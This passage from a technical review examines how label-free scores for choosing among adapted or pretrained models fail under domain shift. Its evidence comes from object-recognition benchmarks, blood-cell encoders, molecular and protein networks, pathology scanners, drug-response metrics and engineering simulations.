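| Source accuracy | 65.6 | +2.1 |
| InfoMax | 64.5 | +1.1 |
| Nuclear norm | 64.3 | +0.8 |
| Mean entropy | 62.1 | −1.3 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5 | −28.9 |

V-measure, which compares clusters with predicted classes as ClassAMI does, had the best average rank of the 15 scores. Choosing models with it still lost more than half of the gain, and it beat source accuracy by only 0.7 points. The oracle gain of 6.4 points also overstates what adaptation achieves. When the researchers used target labels to choose among unadapted models too, those models averaged 65.6%, which reduces the gain to 4.3 points.

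Depending on the algorithm, only 15% to 48% of the snapshots beat the unadapted model, so a developer who picked one at random would usually have done no better than by skipping adaptation. The best scores led to better choices when the researchers took the easy precaution of computing them on target images kept out of the adaptation.

The same study covers two kinds of adaptation that don't use source data. One of them, *source-free adaptation*, trains a finished model further on target images alone. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of household objects in four styles, the unadapted model had an accuracy of 56.5%. The models chosen by V-measure had an average accuracy of 61.3% across three algorithms, while those chosen by mean entropy averaged 35.0%.

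*Test-time adaptation* adjusts the model to each batch of target images as it arrives. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the TENT algorithm raised accuracy from 70.6% to between 76% and 84%, whichever score the researchers used to choose a model. On Office-Home, every model chosen without labels was less accurate than the unadapted model (57.0%), which was also a candidate. Success on corrupted photographs is therefore a poor guide to performance under natural shifts.

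*SKADA-Bench* (2024), which compared methods on several types of data, found a milder result. Eleven adaptation methods ranked above plain source training when the researchers tuned them with target labels, and nine did when the researchers used a score that doesn't require those labels.

### How often each method picks the worst model

Hu and colleagues compared EnsV with eight earlier selection methods, using models from 12 UDA methods, and counted how often each selection method chose the worst model in a pool. Each pool in these counts held seven models, so a random choice would be the worst one time in seven. The *closed-set* tasks have the same classes in source and target, while the *partial-set* tasks have some source classes missing from the target. The last column gives the average accuracy of the chosen models over six UDA methods on Office-Home, where the worst models averaged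 60.26% and the best 70.72%.

| Method | Worst picks, closed-set | Worst picks, partial-set | Worst picks, source-free | Office-Home accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 16 of 110 | 2 of 24 | – | 66.26 |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 15 of 110 | 3 of 24 | – | 66.81 |
| Deep embedded validation | 9 of 110 | 1 of 24 | – | 68.39 |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 1 of 24 | – | 69.68 |
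| Mean entropy | 15 of 131 | 7 of 24 | 16 of 17 | 68.63 |
| InfoMax | 9 of 131 | 12 of 24 | 16 of 17 | 68.84 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 33 of 131 | 3 of 24 | 11 of 17 | 66.02 |
| Corr-C | 80 of 131 | 4 of 24 | 3 of 17 | 61.06 |
| EnsV | 0 of 131 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 17 | 70.36 |
| Random choice (expected) | 15.7 of 110, 18.7 of 131 | 3.4 of 24 | 2.4 of 17 | – |

In the closed-set tasks, source accuracy and importance weighting picked the worst model about as often as random choice would. Mean entropy did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the seven candidates differ in only one hyperparameter. If a score rises steadily with that hyperparameter, it always selects the model at one end of the range, and the worst models are often at the ends.

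EnsV avoided the worst model all 131 times in the closed-set tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck, because random choice would do the same only about twice in a billion attempts. It also avoided the worst model in all 17 source-free tasks, but this is weaker evidence because random choice would do so about 7% of the time. Reverse validation came closest to EnsV among the earlier methods, and Hu and colleagues recommend it for closed-set tasks if the developer can do the extra training.

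InfoMax depends heavily on the mix of classes. It picked the worst model in 7% of the closed-set tasks but in half of the partial-set ones. It gives higher scores to models that spread their predictions over all classes, including those that never occur in the target.

Corr-C's 80 worst picks probably come from reading the score backwards. With $P$ for the prediction matrix, Hu and colleagues define it as

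$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P^\top P)}{\lVert P^\top P\rVert_F},$$

the sum of the diagonal entries of $P^\top P$ divided by the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Its lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when a model gives every image the same probabilities. Its highest is $\sqrt{K}$, or 8.06 with 65 classes, for a model that is certain and spreads its predictions evenly. Hu and colleagues state that lower values indicate better models, so their rule prefers collapsed ones. Deng and colleagues use a close relative, SoftmaxCorr, in the opposite direction, and its rank correlation with model performance averaged 0.845. If the code of Hu and colleagues matches their description, the 80 worst picks are no evidence against the score itself.

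Kay and colleagues' test of the nuclear norm has a similar problem, because they describe choosing the model with the smallest norm, whereas the usual rule is to choose the largest. Their results for other methods are more informative. From photographs to sketches, choosing by EnsV gave a regret of 0.4 points and choosing by source accuracy gave 0.5. On wildlife photographs, the regrets were 0.9 points for EnsV and 9.8 for source accuracy. These results are useful support for EnsV because Kay and colleagues did not propose it.

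### Unrelated models on one test set

Deng and colleagues ranked pools of models that look more like a public repository. For ImageNet and its shifted versions, they used 180 ordinary networks and 90 vision-language models, which, like CLIP, classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. For CIFAR-10, they used 65 networks. The third group of tests covers tissue slides, wildlife photographs and DomainNet. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between score and model performance for eight of the 12 scores.

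| Score | ImageNet (6 test sets) | CIFAR-10 (4 test sets) | Slides, wildlife, DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 |
| MaNo | 0.801 | 0.623 | 0.576 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 |
| Source accuracy plus change in confidence | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.547 |
| Marginal entropy | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.266 |
| InfoMax | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.421 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
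| SoftmaxCorr | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.701 |

The nuclear norm was the only score whose correlation with accuracy stayed above 0.85 in all three groups. On one version of ImageNet, its relation to accuracy was similar for vision-language models and ordinary networks, so it may still work when the candidates include both. SoftmaxCorr had the highest average correlation of all 12 scores on ImageNet, but it needs an estimate of the share of images in each class. Deng and colleagues obtained this by running a large vision-language model on the test images. Such a model may perform poorly on tissue slides, where SoftmaxCorr's correlation was only 0.630.

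The 12 scores in this test don't include plain source accuracy. Two of the scores that did well on ImageNet start from source accuracy and correct it, so we can't tell whether the corrections helped. Deng and colleagues also report correlations but not regret, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by choosing the top-scoring model instead of the best one.

The dataset-centric results measure how well a score tracks one model's accuracy across datasets, rather than how well it ranks models, but they are still relevant to pools that mix architectures. Across corrupted versions of ImageNet, average thresholded confidence explained 98% of the variation in accuracy for DenseNet but only 41% for ConvNeXt, while the nuclear norm explained at least 96% for every network. Average thresholded confidence is therefore a poor basis for comparing architectures, because its relation to accuracy differs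 so much between them.

### How the pool changes the winner

A developer may tune one algorithm or choose among the snapshots of several, and the best score to use can differ between the two cases. Xiong and colleagues tested both, and the table gives more results for the brain-scan transfer described earlier. The middle column gives the average balanced accuracy when each score is used to choose within one of nine algorithms, and the last column gives the accuracy when it is used to choose from all nine together.

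| Score | Within one algorithm (%) | From all nine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class confusion | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| InfoMax | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| Nuclear norm | 83.6 | 81.8 |
| Deep embedded validation, normalised weights | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| Source performance | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Oracle | 89.7 | 93.2 |

Within one algorithm, the three scores that use only target predictions were slightly ahead, but in the mixed pool they fell behind both scores that use source labels. Their results also varied more, with standard deviations of 7 to 10 points across the five data splits, compared with 1.2 and 2.5 for the other two. The exact order is uncertain because the results vary so much and come from a single transfer.

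Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible explanation in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. In a mixed pool, a score may favour snapshots from algorithms that were trained to optimise something similar to what the score measures. To try to prevent this, their method uses each of 13 scores to select one snapshot from every algorithm, then averages the predictions of all the selected snapshots to produce pseudo-labels. The developer chooses the snapshot that agrees best with these pseudo-labels, averaged over the classes.

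This method averaged 84.5% balanced accuracy over seven medical transfers. The average fell to 81.7% when the snapshots nominated using each score could come from the whole pool, regardless of algorithm. The best single score was deep embedded validation with normalised weights, at 81.5%. ClassAMI, which led for three algorithms in 2022, reached 79.7%, below source performance (80.7%). The oracle choice averaged 90.8%.

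The study also tested pseudo-labels from the average of all snapshots, as in EnsV. The chosen models averaged 83.0%, a regret of 7.8 points, compared with 0.36 points for EnsV on Office-Home. The data and metrics differ, and the best of some 1,350 snapshots benefits more from luck than the best of seven. Still, the contrast is a reason not to expect EnsV's results with small pools from a single algorithm to carry over to large mixed pools.

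Regrets are also hard to compare when the gap between the best and worst models varies. On Office-Home, Hu and colleagues found that this gap was 19.2 points for one UDA method, MDD, and 5.2 points for another, MCC. The models chosen by soft neighbourhood density were 11.2 points below the best on MDD and 2.3 below on MCC. Those losses are 58% and 44% of the gap, so the score did poorly in both cases, even though its regret was much smaller on MCC.

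### Selecting by a score that was also the training objective

Mean entropy and InfoMax each picked the worst model in 16 of the 17 source-free tasks. Most of these failures involved SHOT, an algorithm that was used in 16 of the tasks and trains by maximising the same information measure that InfoMax computes. On Office-Home, both scores chose the worst SHOT model in every task. The chosen models averaged 67.2%, compared with 72.1% for the best.

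If the training algorithm optimises a score, accuracy may rise with that score at first, but strong optimisation can push the model towards confident wrong answers while the score keeps improving. In that case, choosing the model with the highest score selects the one pushed furthest towards such answers.

TENT, which adapts a model by minimising the entropy of its predictions, is the most extreme case. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, TENT models selected by entropy had an accuracy of 2.4% on Office-Home, close to the 1.5% expected from guessing among 65 classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, TENT with entropy selection reached 83.2%, against 84.8% for the oracle choice. Using the same objective for adaptation and selection is therefore dangerous mainly when adaptation can go badly wrong, and a developer can't tell from the score whether it has.

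A score can pick a bad model even when the adaptation method does not optimise that score. On Office-Home, test-time adaptation with SHOT fell to about 9% when the researchers chose by V-measure, which SHOT does not optimise. Many scores fail together if most of the settings in a pool ruin the model.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) also reports degenerate models when the selection score was part of the adaptation objective. Accuracy on source data was the only measure there that clearly separated usable models from degenerate ones without labels from the new domain. For some of the other scores, the gap to the oracle choice widened as the test conditions got harder.

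The evidence from ordinary UDA is less dramatic. In the benchmark of Musgrave and colleagues, ClassAMI ranked snapshots from the algorithm that maximises the nuclear norm better than the nuclear norm itself did. UDA trains on source labels throughout, which probably keeps many models from collapsing.

### Missing class priors and metrics

The object benchmarks don't reproduce the class priors of any particular deployment. The partial-set tasks remove whole classes and the wildlife photographs are naturally uneven, but neither resembles a clinic where one patient in 100 has the disease. The medical collections of Xiong and colleagues come closer because prevalence differs between source and target. But 14% to 73% of cases are positive, depending on the collection, which is far more than in most screening programmes. These tests therefore don't cover the conditions in which scores that reward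 an even spread of predictions are most likely to fail.

Most of these tests mainly use accuracy, and some use balanced accuracy or macro-F1. None ranks models by how many patients they miss at a fixed false-alarm rate, or by their results in the worst-served group of patients. The worst-case counts also depend on the metric. In the three-model example, a method that chose the collapsed model C would have no failures counted against it if the metric were accuracy.

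Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their tests overlap. Musgrave and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* all found soft neighbourhood density unreliable, but all three rely heavily on Office-31 and Office-Home, with similar networks and several of the same algorithms. A hospital has little basis for assuming that a method that did well on pictures of household objects will rank its X-ray models correctly.

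## Rankings that failed in medicine and biology

Some methods have done no better than random choice at picking models for cell images, molecules and proteins. The researchers in these cases had the target labels, so they could measure how much each wrong choice reduced performance.

### Fifteen encoders for white blood cells

A laboratory may stain and photograph white blood cells differently from the laboratory that supplied a model's training data. To test how this affects model choice, Sharma and Tapadiva compared 15 *encoders*, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a logistic regression on its output to classify cells as neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils or basophils. They trained it on 70% of the 10,298 images in the Acevedo collection, then tested it on the other 30% and, without retraining, on three collections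 from other equipment (Matek, MLL23 and Raabin).

Their metric, macro-F1, is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the five cell types, so rare basophils count as much as common neutrophils. If 62 of 100 cells are neutrophils, a model that calls every cell a neutrophil has an accuracy of 0.62. Its F1 is 0.77 for neutrophils and 0 for the other four types, so its macro-F1 is 0.15.

On Acevedo, the 15 encoders scored between 0.980 and 0.997. DinoBloom-L, built for blood cells, came first. The table shows what a laboratory would have lost by choosing it. The regret for random choice is the best encoder's score minus the average score of all 15.

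| Target | Best encoder's macro-F1 | DinoBloom-L | Regret of choosing by source score | Expected regret of random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matek | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0 | 0.130 |
| Raabin | 0.450 | 0.385 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| MLL23 | 0.704 | 0.552 | 0.151 | 0.149 |

On MLL23, the most shifted target, DinoBloom-L came 10th, and choosing by source score was no better than choosing at random. The best encoder there was RedDino, whose developers focused on red blood cells rather than white ones. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over DinoBloom-L was 0.134 to 0.168, so chance variation in the sample of test images doesn't explain the lead.

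The source scores gave little basis for choosing, since all 15 lay within 0.017 of each other. When Sharma and Tapadiva used each collection in turn as the source, the leading encoder lost first place in 8 of 12 transfers and the median rank transfer was 0.45, so the choice of Acevedo as the source does not explain the failure. The median rose to 0.65 when they replaced the logistic regression with a simpler rule that gives each cell the label of the most similar source cell. But from Acevedo to Raabin, that rule had a rank transfer of only 0.34, and using its source scores to choose an encoder gave a regret of 0.129, twice that of the logistic regression.

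Unlabelled images would have been enough to detect the shift, but not to predict which encoder would still perform well. Using the encoders' output, a linear classifier identified which of the four collections a cell came from with an average accuracy of 99.7%, even when every collection had the same mix of cell types. Its accuracy for a given encoder was unrelated to how much that encoder's macro-F1 fell. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) had reported a similar result for detectors of dividing cells in breast tumours. The detectors' average F1 was 0.683 when the training images came from the same scanner as the test images and 0.325 when they came from one other scanner, but a distance based on how easily a classifier separates the domains did not reflect this drop.

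Simulated shifts would not have helped much. DinoBloom's output hardly changed when Sharma and Tapadiva artificially altered the stain colours, but the model still did badly on MLL23.

### A class prior that reverses a score

The same study tested marginal entropy, which is higher when predictions are spread more evenly over the classes. With equal numbers of each cell type, its rank correlation with macro-F1 on MLL23 was 0.89, and selecting encoders by it did as well as the oracle choice. Sharma and Tapadiva then resampled the MLL23 images to other class priors, including one that approximates normal adult blood.

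| Class prior | Entropy of the true class shares | Regret, marginal entropy | Regret, source score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (20% each) | 1.61 | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Few lymphocytes (2%) | 1.40 | 0.252 | 0.122 |
| Like normal blood (62% neutrophils, 30% lymphocytes) | 0.93 | 0.290 | 0.151 |
| Mostly neutrophils (80%) | 0.78 | 0.372 | 0.139 |

Marginal entropy had about two to three times the regret of the source score under every uneven prior. Its regret stayed high whether the laboratory had 8 images or 400, so more unlabelled cells would not have helped.

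When blood is mostly neutrophils, a good model should predict mostly neutrophils, but ranking by marginal entropy penalises it for doing so. A perfect, fully certain model can therefore rank below one that misclassifies a quarter of all neutrophils, spreading them evenly over the other four types. On balanced blood, their marginal entropies are 1.61 and 1.60, so the perfect model ranks first. On the prior that resembles normal blood, they are 0.93 and 1.25, so the worse model ranks first, even though its error rate on neutrophils is the same.

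The balanced test was therefore a poor guide to clinical use, although benchmarks are often prepared this way. A laboratory that relied only on the balanced results would have replaced its source ranking with a worse one.

Two scores based on agreement also did well on balanced data. One is the average rate at which an encoder's predictions match those of the other 14. The other multiplies an encoder's source accuracy by the ratio of its agreement on target images to its agreement on source images. Both had a regret of 0.051, compared with 0.235 for source accuracy. Sharma and Tapadiva did not test either score with uneven priors, but they suspect that both may share marginal entropy's weakness. This is plausible because, in a sample that is 80% neutrophils, a model that calls nearly everything a neutrophil will agree with most competent models on most cells but have a very low macro-F1.

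### Lymphocytes counted as neutrophils

The fall in macro-F1 came mostly from confusion between particular cell types. On MLL23, DinoBloom-B, which is from the same family as the model that ranked first on the source data, correctly identified 16% of lymphocytes. It misclassified 57% of them as neutrophils and 26% as monocytes, and it misclassified 45% of eosinophils as neutrophils. DINOv2-B, a general-purpose encoder, correctly identified 82% of the lymphocytes in the same images.

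In a sample where 30 of 100 cells are lymphocytes, DinoBloom-B would label about 5 of them correctly and about 17 as neutrophils. A doctor would see a blood count with too few lymphocytes and too many neutrophils, which can look like an infection.

Overall accuracy can hide this failure. If 5% of the cells are lymphocytes, missing 84% of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but if half are lymphocytes, it lowers accuracy by 42 points. Ulichney and Coston describe more generally how average performance on a test set conceals failures when a model makes more errors on kinds of cases that are rarer in the test set than in deployment. Those cases can be a cell type, as here, or a group of patients, like the X-ray patients with pleural conditions for whom the models with better overall results did worse. Sharma and Tapadiva could not separate their data by patient, because the public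 collections do not consistently identify patients.

Selective labels, where only some patients have an observed outcome, can also hide a subgroup. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of heart emergencies that includes heart attacks, from electrocardiograms. Part of the target can look predictable among the patients with observed outcomes even when the electrocardiogram contains little information about it. Models that rely on a relation found only in those patients may then rank higher than they should.

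The confusion of lymphocytes with neutrophils also makes the usual correction for a new class prior fail. Black box shift estimation assumes that a model confuses the classes as often on the target as on the source. The classifiers made almost no errors on Acevedo, so the method barely corrects the class shares they predict on the target. With the blood-like prior, DinoBloom-B's misread lymphocytes alone would raise the estimated share of neutrophils from 62% to about 79%. When Sharma and Tapadiva used the method to adjust predictions, macro-F1 fell in all 18 combinations of target and prior, by 0.035 on average. Both the prior and the appearance of the cells had changed, so this was not label shift alone.

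The rise in average calibration error mentioned earlier, from 0.004 to 0.35, was uneven. Of the 15 encoders, 13 were worst calibrated on Raabin, with errors between 0.31 and 0.63. Confidence was therefore useless for ranking. On balanced MLL23 images, the rank correlation between mean confidence and macro-F1 was 0.04. Temperature scaling fitted on the source reduced the calibration error only to 0.32, because the models were already well calibrated there, so the fitted temperature was close to 1. Fitting it on 32 labelled target images reduced the error to 0.09, close to the 0.07 reached with all the target labels.

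### What the encoders had already seen

DinoBloom-L's fall in the ranking is hard to interpret because its developers had trained it on every collection in the study except Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva identified an anonymous collection in its training data as MLL23. The model did badly on the target images even though one would expect familiarity with them to help. The study has no target that is new to DinoBloom, so it cannot separate the effect of prior exposure from that of the scanner. RedDino's training data also overlapped with public blood-cell collections.

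Sharma and Tapadiva tested whether exposure can inflate results by training a clean encoder further on labelled Matek images and then fitting a new classifier on Acevedo. Macro-F1 rose by 0.281 on Matek and by 0.148 on MLL23, so exposure to Matek produced an extra gain of 0.133 on that collection. But DinoBloom was trained on images without labels, so its exposure may have had a different effect.

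Image size also explains part of the fall. All encoders received images 224 pixels wide, while DinoBloom's default is 518. On a smaller test set, the larger size raised DinoBloom-L from 0.559 to 0.628, which would put it in the middle of the ranking instead of 10th. It still trailed the smaller DinoBloom-S (0.698) and RedDino (0.646). Its exact rank is therefore less certain than the finding that the top model on the source data was not the best choice.

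### Molecules, proteins and drugs

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, studied model choice for tasks with a numerical answer, such as how easily a compound crosses a layer of intestinal cells or how well a protein variant functions. Each pool held 48 small neural networks that differed in learning rate, regularisation, width and depth. The researchers repeated every experiment 20 or 30 times, with a new pool each time, and compared the networks' ranking on held-out source data with their ranking in deployment.

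For the molecular tasks, rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77. It was 0.72 even on a task where the validation molecules resembled the training molecules but all the deployment molecules had chemical skeletons, or *scaffolds*, that were absent from the training data. Rank transfer was only 0.19 for predicting how cancer cells respond to new drugs, 0.01 for variants of the enzyme amylase, and −0.10 for a protein task called Hydrophobic Core.

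A harder target does not by itself change the order of the models. In another experiment, the researchers moved the examples that were difficult for all networks into the deployment set of the drug-response task, expecting to make validation fail. Rank transfer instead rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and 0.71 in the other. The difficult examples hurt every network by a similar amount, so the ranking did not change.

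On Hydrophobic Core, the network that is best in validation is not the best in deployment. Training and validation use only the less functional half of the protein variants, and every variant in deployment is more functional than any of these, so the networks must predict values outside their training range. Compared with the network chosen by validation, the oracle choice typically had about twice the learning rate, four times the width and less regularisation. No validation set drawn from the less functional half could have shown that these settings would work better in deployment.

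### Scores based on flatness

When validation fails, a developer might look for a score that needs no validation data. One candidate is the *flatness* of the training loss, meaning how little the loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, measures this. At a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance $\epsilon$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rise is 0.01 if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 2 and 1.0 if it is 200. Developers who use this score hope that a network in a flat region will also tolerate a change in the data.

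Nagarsekar and colleagues tested $\lambda_{\max}$ and a cheaper score of their own, which uses the outputs (*activations*) of the network's hidden units:

$$P = \max_{\mathcal{B}} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert A_{\ell,\mathcal{B}}\rVert_F^2}{|\mathcal{B}|\,w_\ell}.$$

$A_{\ell,\mathcal{B}}$ contains the activations of layer $\ell$ for a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of training examples, $w_\ell$ is the layer's width, and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. For each batch, the formula gives the mean squared activation per unit, averaged over the layers. The score is the highest of these averages across the batches, and the developer picks the network with the lowest score.

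The researchers justify the score with a theorem about the last layer. Let $R$ be the largest batch average of the squared length of the last hidden layer's activations. For a network with one output and $m$ training examples, the Hessian with respect to the last layer's weights has a Frobenius norm between $R/m$ and $R$. With 1,000 examples, the norm is between 0.001 and 1 for a network with $R = 1$, and between 0.002 and 2 for one with $R = 2$. These ranges overlap from 0.002 to 1, so the theorem does not establish which network is flatter. It also does not cover the score's division by width or its averaging over layers.

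The table shows how well the chosen networks did, after the researchers had removed networks that were mostly inactive.

| Task and metric | Rank transfer | Source validation | Activation score | $\lambda_{\max}$ | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, new scaffolds (mean absolute error, lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Drug response, new drugs (Pearson correlation) | 0.19 | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.480 |
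| Amylase (Spearman correlation) | 0.01 | 0.011 | −0.010 | −0.062 | −0.015 |
| Hydrophobic Core (Spearman correlation) | −0.10 | 0.320 | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.312 |

The activation score performed about as well as validation on the molecular tasks, where validation already worked. On Hydrophobic Core, where a replacement for validation would have been most useful, the score did slightly worse than random choice, and $\lambda_{\max}$ did much worse. Among networks of the same architecture, sharper minima actually tended to have lower deployment loss on Hydrophobic Core, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

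On Hydrophobic Core, the network chosen by validation had a mean squared error of 22.9, compared with 23.0 for random choice and 20.6 for the oracle choice, so better networks were available. Choosing the smallest network gave 22.1, but only because the small networks' other settings, which were effectively random, happened to suit the task better. Even the oracle choice made large errors. The researchers measured squared error in units of the training data's variance, so 20.6 corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 training standard deviations.

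The researchers added each network's rank on validation loss to its rank on the activation score, and chose the network with the lowest sum. This lowered the deployment error significantly in three of their four main tests, but raised it significantly on Hydrophobic Core. A developer without target labels would not have known which outcome to expect.

### Why a smaller gap can mean a higher loss

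The activation score was not meaningless. Among networks with similar architectures and learning rates, a lower score went with a smaller *generalisation gap* on the molecular tasks (rank correlations of about 0.16 to 0.35) and on amylase (0.56). The gap is deployment loss minus training loss, so

$$L_{\text{deployment}} = L_{\text{training}} + \text{gap}.$$

Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.40 between training and deployment loss, while another has a training loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.15. Their deployment losses are 0.50 and 0.60, so the first network is better, but ranking by gap puts the second one first. Accuracy gaps have the same drawback, as already described. Measuring the gap more exactly would not help, because the error comes from leaving out the training loss.

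An untrained or collapsed network is the extreme case. If it always predicts the average training value, its training loss is high, but its deployment loss may be hardly any higher, which would make the gap between them near zero. A score that predicted this gap perfectly would rank the network above almost any that had learned something.

In the experiments without a validation set, Nagarsekar and colleagues also combined the activation score with training loss, ranking networks by the sum of their ranks on the two measures. The chosen networks had a lower median error than those chosen by training loss alone in all four conditions, and a lower median error than randomly chosen networks in three. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and they caution that their results don't show flatness scores to be uninformative. All of their networks were small and used fixed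 descriptions of molecules and proteins, so large pretrained models may behave differently.

### The lowest score went to dead networks

On amylase, the activation score at first appeared to work very well. In all 20 repetitions, the model selected by activation score had a lower squared error than the one selected by validation, with a median improvement of 1.39.

The researchers found that in the median chosen network, 99.8% of the hidden units were *dead*, meaning that they output zero for every training example checked. Such a network passes almost no information from input to output, so it predicts nearly the same value for every variant. Zeros also give the lowest possible activation score. Constant predictors (networks whose predictions had a standard deviation below 0.000001) had a median score of 0.00002, compared with 0.015 for other networks. The method chose a constant predictor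 in 16 of the 20 repetitions, although they made up only about 24% of the candidates. $\lambda_{\max}$ chose one in every repetition.

The chosen networks had a median squared error of 1.145, compared with 2.54 for those chosen by validation. Predicting the training average also gave 1.145, and almost no network in the pools did better. But a model that predicts the same value for every variant can't help a biologist choose which ones to make. In 14 of the 20 repetitions, the predictions were exactly constant, so their rank correlation with the true values was undefined.

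The rank transfer was negative in the full pools (−0.75) because the dead networks did badly in validation and well in deployment. It rose to 0.01 after the researchers removed every network with more than half of its units dead.

With only the constant predictors removed, the score still chose networks with a median of 96% dead units and predictions that varied by about 0.00001. Under the stricter rule, its median advantage over validation shrank from 1.39 to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers set that rule after seeing the amylase result and reported both analyses. Hydrophobic Core pools also contained many partly dead networks, but the training average was a poor prediction there, so collapse gave no advantage.

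### The same slides on five scanners

In the blood-cell study, the patients, laboratories and equipment changed together. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) changed only the equipment. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one hospital on five devices and compared 14 encoders on tasks such as predicting tumour grade. Because every device scanned the same tissue, neither the class prior nor the meaning of the labels could differ.

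AUC remained largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. If a new scanner added 1 to every patient's predicted log-odds of a high-grade tumour, a probability of 0.40 would become 0.64, and every patient between 0.27 and 0.50 would move above a cut-off of 0.50. AUC would stay the same because the order would, but the hospital would treat these patients differently.

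A ranking by AUC would have missed the problem even with perfect target labels. No encoder was reliably robust, and robustness did not simply depend on an encoder's size, age or amount of training data, so none of these could be used to rank the encoders instead. Encoders trained on both images and text seemed less sensitive to the scanner, but they were not among the best at the prediction tasks. A hospital might therefore have to choose between better discrimination and more stable probabilities. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites PathoROB, a benchmark of 20 pathology models with data from 34 medical centres, which also showed persistent sensitivity to differences unrelated to biology.

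### A drug-response winner that came fifth

The choice of metric can itself cause a ranking to fail. In *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) compared six models that predict how a drug will change the activity of 12,995 genes in one type of human cell. The test drugs had scaffolds absent from the training data. The researchers had entered a contest but didn't have its official weights at first, so they gave more weight to genes whose activity varies little. The official metric gives more weight to the genes that each drug affects.

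| Model | Place by the substitute metric | Place by the official metric | Official error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 2 | 1 | 0.498 |
| Deep network with information on similar drugs | 3 | 2 | 0.501 |
| Average response of similar drugs | 6 | 3 | 0.511 |
| Linear model on chemical descriptors | 4 | 4 | 0.511 |
| Linear model on chemical fingerprints | 1 | 5 | 0.513 |
| Average response of all drugs | 5 | 6 | 0.539 |

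An invented example shows how this can happen. A drug changes one gene out of ten. Model P predicts that change exactly but is off by 0.5 on each of the other nine genes, while model Q is right about those nine but off by 1 on the changed gene. With equal weights, the mean squared errors are 0.225 for P and 0.100 for Q. If the changed gene gets a weight of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, the errors become 0.023 for P and 0.910 for Q.

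Bisht and Agarwal describe the rankings by the substitute and official metrics as almost the reverse of each other, but the rank correlation is 0.2, so they are closer to unrelated. The linear model that ranked first by the substitute metric was moderately worse than the best model, with an official error 0.015 higher, about a third of the range between the best and worst models. The researchers had labels throughout, and a label-free score that perfectly reproduced the substitute ranking would have led to the same mistake.

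### Lower error overall, higher error in the stressed part

Engineering has the same problem. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025) tested networks that replace slow physical simulations, including those of sheet metal under a punch and of an electric motor's rotor at the speed where it might burst. The networks learned from one range of designs and then predicted deformation and stress for designs outside it. The researchers applied four unsupervised domain adaptation algorithms and chose among the resulting models by source performance, importance weighting or deep embedded validation.

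None of the three selection methods was consistently the best. Across 13 combinations of task and architecture, source performance gave the best result six times, importance weighting four times and deep embedded validation three times. The researchers identified the best method in each case from errors on the target domain, so an engineer who must choose one method in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

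For sheet metal, the best adapted model had an overall error of 0.055, down from 0.072 without adaptation. But its error for stress along the centre line, which engineers use in practice, rose from 0.032 to 0.132. Using target labels to choose a model by overall error (the oracle choice) did no better, with a stress error of 0.138.

### Causes and warning signs

| Failure | Cause | Sign visible without target labels | Harm |
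|---|---|---|---|
| The source leader drops to 10th of 15 (Sharma and Tapadiva) | Source scores are nearly equal | All scores lie within 0.017 | Macro-F1 is 0.15 below the best encoder's |
| Marginal entropy picks poor encoders (same study) | The score rewards even predictions, but the classes are uneven | Normal blood is known to be mostly neutrophils | Regret of 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Errors concentrate in one cell type (same study) | An encoder confuses lymphocytes with neutrophils on new equipment | Encoders report very different shares of lymphocytes | A misleading blood count |
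| Probabilities shift between scanners (Thiringer and colleagues) | Encoders respond to the scanner as well as the tissue | The same slide gets different probabilities on two scanners | Patients cross a treatment cut-off |
| Validation no longer finds the best network (Nagarsekar and colleagues) | Deployment values lie outside the training range | The purpose of the task, which is to find better variants than the known ones | Squared error of 22.9 instead of 20.6 |
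| A gap score picks the worse network (same study) | The score leaves out training loss | Candidates differ in training loss | Higher deployment loss |
| A flatness score picks dead networks (same study) | Inactive units lower the score | Predictions hardly vary | No information about which variant to make |
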